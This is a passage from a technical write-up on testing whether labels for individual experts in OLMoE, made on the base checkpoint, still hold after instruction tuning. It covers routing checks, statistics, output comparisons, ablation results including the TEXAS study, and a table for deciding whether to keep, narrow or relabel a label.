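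A passage highlighted for another expert in the same layer may still not be a true negative, because the tested expert may run on it too. OLMoE runs eight of a layer's 64 experts on each token, so when one expert runs on a token, each of the other 63 has on average a 7 in 63 chance, about 11 percent, of also running on it. The experimenter should check the routing record and drop any highlighted token on which the tested expert also runs. This check should be done separately for each checkpoint, because a true negative in the base may be a positive in the instruct checkpoint.

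The tokens that an expert gained or lost after instruction tuning are worth scoring separately. If the LaTeX expert now runs on many tokens that it did not run on before, and the judge finds that most of them fit the label, the expert serves the same function on more text; if most do not fit, it has acquired another use. If the tokens it lost fit the label, the router now sends some of the labelled work to other experts.

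### Why one average is not enough

The invented average of 0.78 could come from a layer in which all 64 labels slipped a little. It could equally come from a layer in which 52 labels score 0.84, as good as fresh ones, and the other 12 score 0.52, no better than labels for the wrong expert:

(52 × 0.84 + 12 × 0.52) / 64 = 0.78

In the first case, the labels are slightly worse everywhere but probably still usable. In the second, 12 labels, almost one in five, are worthless and would mislead an auditor who relied on them, and the average doesn't show which ones they are.

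Scores for individual experts need more passages than an average does. With ten positives, as in the test by Herbst and colleagues, a recall of 0.8 has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 200 positives. It takes fewer passages to screen every expert with a few dozen and then retest only those whose labels scored poorly. The retest should use new passages because some labels will have scored poorly only by chance.

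Testing many labels also produces false alarms. If no label in OLMoE had changed and the experimenter tested all 1,024 at the 5 percent level, about 51 would still appear to have changed. A standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged labels.

### Comparing the expert's output on identical inputs

Detection scores cannot reveal an expert that receives the same tokens but now processes them differently. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) compares how far several fine-tuning methods move the router's probabilities and the layers' outputs from those of the base model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed routing considerably. A method called ExpertCondenser hardly changed routing, but it changed the layers' outputs more than the other methods did. Labels for a model tuned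 this way might pass every routing test and still be wrong about what the experts output.

The output measure in that study covers a whole layer, so it doesn't show which experts changed. For one expert, the experimenter saves the vectors h that reach it in the base checkpoint and feeds each of them to the old expert E and the new expert E'. The result is

relative change = ‖E'(h) − E(h)‖ / ‖E(h)‖

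Unlike cosine similarity, this measure also detects changes in the output's length. The same comparison should also be run on the vectors h' that reach the expert in the instruct checkpoint, because tuning may have changed the expert's output mainly for inputs that the base model rarely produces.

The experimenter can get a low reference point for similarity by feeding the same vectors to a different expert in the layer. In the merged models that Wang, Gu and colleagues studied, the experts that joined a selection had outputs almost unrelated to those of the experts that left it. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between the outputs of the old and new versions of an expert would therefore show that it is recognisably the same expert, but its label might no longer hold, because the part of the output that changed could be what the label describes. Comparing the tokens that each version promotes tests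 the label more directly.

### Repeating the attribution test

The trigger-target test from Herbst and colleagues uses short texts written from the label, so it needs little change to run on a second checkpoint. The experimenter runs the base label's texts through the base and instruct checkpoints and records how often the router selects the expert at the trigger, how much the expert adds to the target word's score, and how often the expert ranks first in its layer.

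When a trigger word splits into several tokens, Herbst and colleagues use the one where the expert has the highest routing weight. Applying this rule separately to each checkpoint could give results from different places in the text. It is better to choose the position in the base checkpoint and reuse it for the instruct checkpoint.

The results from both checkpoints also need a baseline, which can come from texts written for other experts in the layer. Twenty texts per expert are too few to judge a single label, because if the expert ranked first on 12 of them, that share would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

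To test the label in chat, the experimenter can put the same sentences into the assistant's turn of a conversation. If the expert still raises the target word's probability in plain text but not in the assistant's turn, its label should be limited to plain text.

### Removing the expert from both checkpoints

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows a simple way to run the removal test. For each prompt, the researchers found the expert with the highest routing weight in each layer and set that expert's weights to zero, one layer at a time. After the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert that they associate with medical contexts lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.

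To test a label, the order has to be reversed. The experimenter chooses the expert because of its label, writes down which predictions should suffer, and only then removes it. Otherwise it is easy to find some damaged word that seems to fit. The test also needs control text that the label does not cover:

selective damage = rise in loss on labelled text − rise in loss on control text

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing the LaTeX expert raises the loss on closing brackets by 0.30 in the base checkpoint and 0.12 in the instruct checkpoint. On other text, the loss rises by 0.02 in both. The selective damage then falls from 0.28 to 0.10. The expert may be contributing less, or other experts may now perform part of the same function. The second explanation is more likely if the expert's output on identical inputs has not changed and the router still selects it with the same weight.

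Other parts of the network may compensate when an expert is removed, which complicates comparing the damage in the base and instruct models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose (2026)* examines single neurons that respond when researchers remove another part of the network. The same backup neurons responded in the base and instruct checkpoints. In one comparison, they restored 11 to 13 percent of the lost effect in the base checkpoint and 6 to 9 percent in the instruct checkpoint. In another, they restored 22 to 27 percent in the base and 9 to 10 percent in the instruct checkpoint. In absolute terms, however, the response was stronger in the instruct versions of Qwen and Mistral. The damage should therefore be reported both in absolute terms and relative to the model's performance before the removal. Finding no damage is weak evidence that an expert has lost its role, because other experts may have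 compensated for its removal.

### TEXAS: base experts in a fine-tuned model

The closest published experiment to this removal test is in *TEXAS* (2026). Deng, Wang and colleagues identified experts in the base version of OLMoE, fine-tuned the model, and then disabled those experts in the fine-tuned checkpoint.

To find a task's experts, the team had the base model attempt every training problem for that task. They then fed it the reference answers and recorded the share of answer tokens on which each expert ran. An expert counted as a task expert if it ran significantly more often on answers to problems the base model had solved than on answers to problems it hadn't, and if it was among the 16 most active experts in its layer on answers to the solved problems. For school mathematics, 157 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts met both conditions.

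The fine-tuning used low-rank adapters on all the experts and trained the routers. Afterwards, the team disabled at most two task experts per layer by setting their outputs to zero. For comparison, they disabled the same number of experts chosen either at random or because they ran most often on the task's training data. The scores are averages over three sets of disabled experts.

| Benchmark | None disabled | Random experts | Most-used experts | Task experts |
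|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30.8 | 25.8 | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 13.8 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 13.8 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.0 | 48.9 | 48.1 | 46.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 26.9 | 25.6 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Disabling the task experts did the most harm on all six benchmarks. On GSM8K, disabling at most 32 experts removed more than three quarters of the score. The base checkpoint was therefore still useful for identifying which experts matter for a task after fine-tuning. This is the most encouraging evidence for reusing base labels because it concerns what the experts contribute, not just how often they run.

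This experiment is not yet a test of labels, because it linked experts to a task without describing what each one does. An expert could matter for mathematics before and after tuning but do quite different things there. The masks also removed up to 32 experts at once, so the results are weak evidence about any single expert. Masking the most-used experts also caused most of the damage on GSM8K, so a simple usage count captured much of what the more careful selection found.

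The tuning also differs from ordinary instruction tuning because each checkpoint was trained on a single task and everything outside the experts and routers stayed frozen. The routers' inputs therefore probably changed less than they would in a released chat model. Deng and colleagues did not disable the same experts in the base checkpoint, so their results don't show whether tuning made those experts more or less important. Accuracy would be a poor measure for that comparison because the base model solves only 4.7 percent of GSM8K problems, so its score could not fall much. The loss on reference answers would work for both checkpoints.

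### Does changed routing change behavior?

A failed routing test doesn't show whether the change in routing matters to the model's answers. Caruzzo and colleagues argue that routing differences alone are not evidence that it does. Their evidence comes from one model, which they ran with and without a worked example on 200 medical and 200 mathematics questions. They then split each layer's change into a part due to routing and a part due to the layer's input.

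What reaches later layers depends on the size of the routing part A relative to the residual stream r. With y for the layer's output, this is

‖A‖ / ‖r‖ = (‖A‖ / ‖y‖) × (‖y‖ / ‖r‖)

On the medical questions, the routing part was about the same size relative to the layer's output in Qwen3-30B-A3B (0.133) and OLMoE (0.124). But Qwen3's expert layers contribute less to the residual stream, so the routing part came to only 0.019 of it, compared with 0.056 in OLMoE. The same drop in routing overlap could therefore affect two models very differently.

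The team added each part to the layers' outputs in three models. The routing part had 1.5 to 2.1 times the effect of a random vector of the same length, while the input part had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of such a vector. So most of the worked example's effect on the models' predictions came from the changed inputs, not the changed selection of experts.

These results do not transfer directly to a base checkpoint and its instruct checkpoint, because both runs used the same weights and the paper explicitly excludes models with separately trained parameters. The paper measures next-token choices, not complete answers, and the size of the routing part in the residual stream did not predict which of the three models would change most. The split is also partly a matter of choice, because calculating the routing part from the other run's inputs gave a vector of similar length that typically differed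 from the original by 36 to 65 percent of its length.

The method is still useful for comparing two checkpoints, but it needs an extra part for the change in the experts' weights. Before interpreting the parts, the experimenter should confirm that they add up to the observed change. Caruzzo and colleagues required agreement to within 2 percent and excluded a quantized model, one with weights stored at reduced precision, because it missed that threshold by a wide margin. The experimenter could then add the routing part to the base checkpoint, with random vectors as a control, to test whether rerouting alone moves its predictions towards those of the instruct checkpoint.

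Even if this experiment finds no effect, another expert may now perform the function the old label describes, which would leave the label on the wrong expert. That error is tolerable in a rough account of what a layer does, but not when someone plans to switch off or edit a particular expert.

### When there is no base checkpoint

If a developer publishes only the instruct checkpoint, there are no base labels to test. Labels from a related model with different starting weights can't replace them, because experts with the same number in the two models don't correspond. The labels have to come from the instruct checkpoint itself, and they still need separate scores on ordinary text and chat. If the developer later releases a version trained further from that checkpoint, the crossed design applies to the two versions.

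### Keep, narrow or relabel

No study has established how much of its score a label must keep to remain useful. A reasonable rule is that a base label holds if its score on the instruct checkpoint is within the range of scores from several fresh labels and clearly above its own floor. If an expert has no fresh labels, the base label's drop in score between checkpoints can be compared with the drops in the sample. If the result is too uncertain to classify, the label should count as untested.

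In the table, "function" covers the output comparison and the attribution test. Results from removing an expert can strengthen a decision to keep its label, but a lack of damage alone should not overturn that decision.

| Base label on the base | On the instruct checkpoint, ordinary text | On the instruct checkpoint, chat text | Function | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fits | holds | holds | unchanged | Keep the label. |
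| fits | holds | holds | not tested | Keep it as a description of routing only. |
| fits | holds | fails | unchanged on ordinary text | Narrow it to ordinary text and write a separate label for chat. |
| fits | holds | holds | changed | Keep the description of when the expert runs and relabel what it does. |
| fits | fails | any result | any result | Relabel. |
| does not fit | any result | any result | any result | Relabel, because the label was never reliable. |
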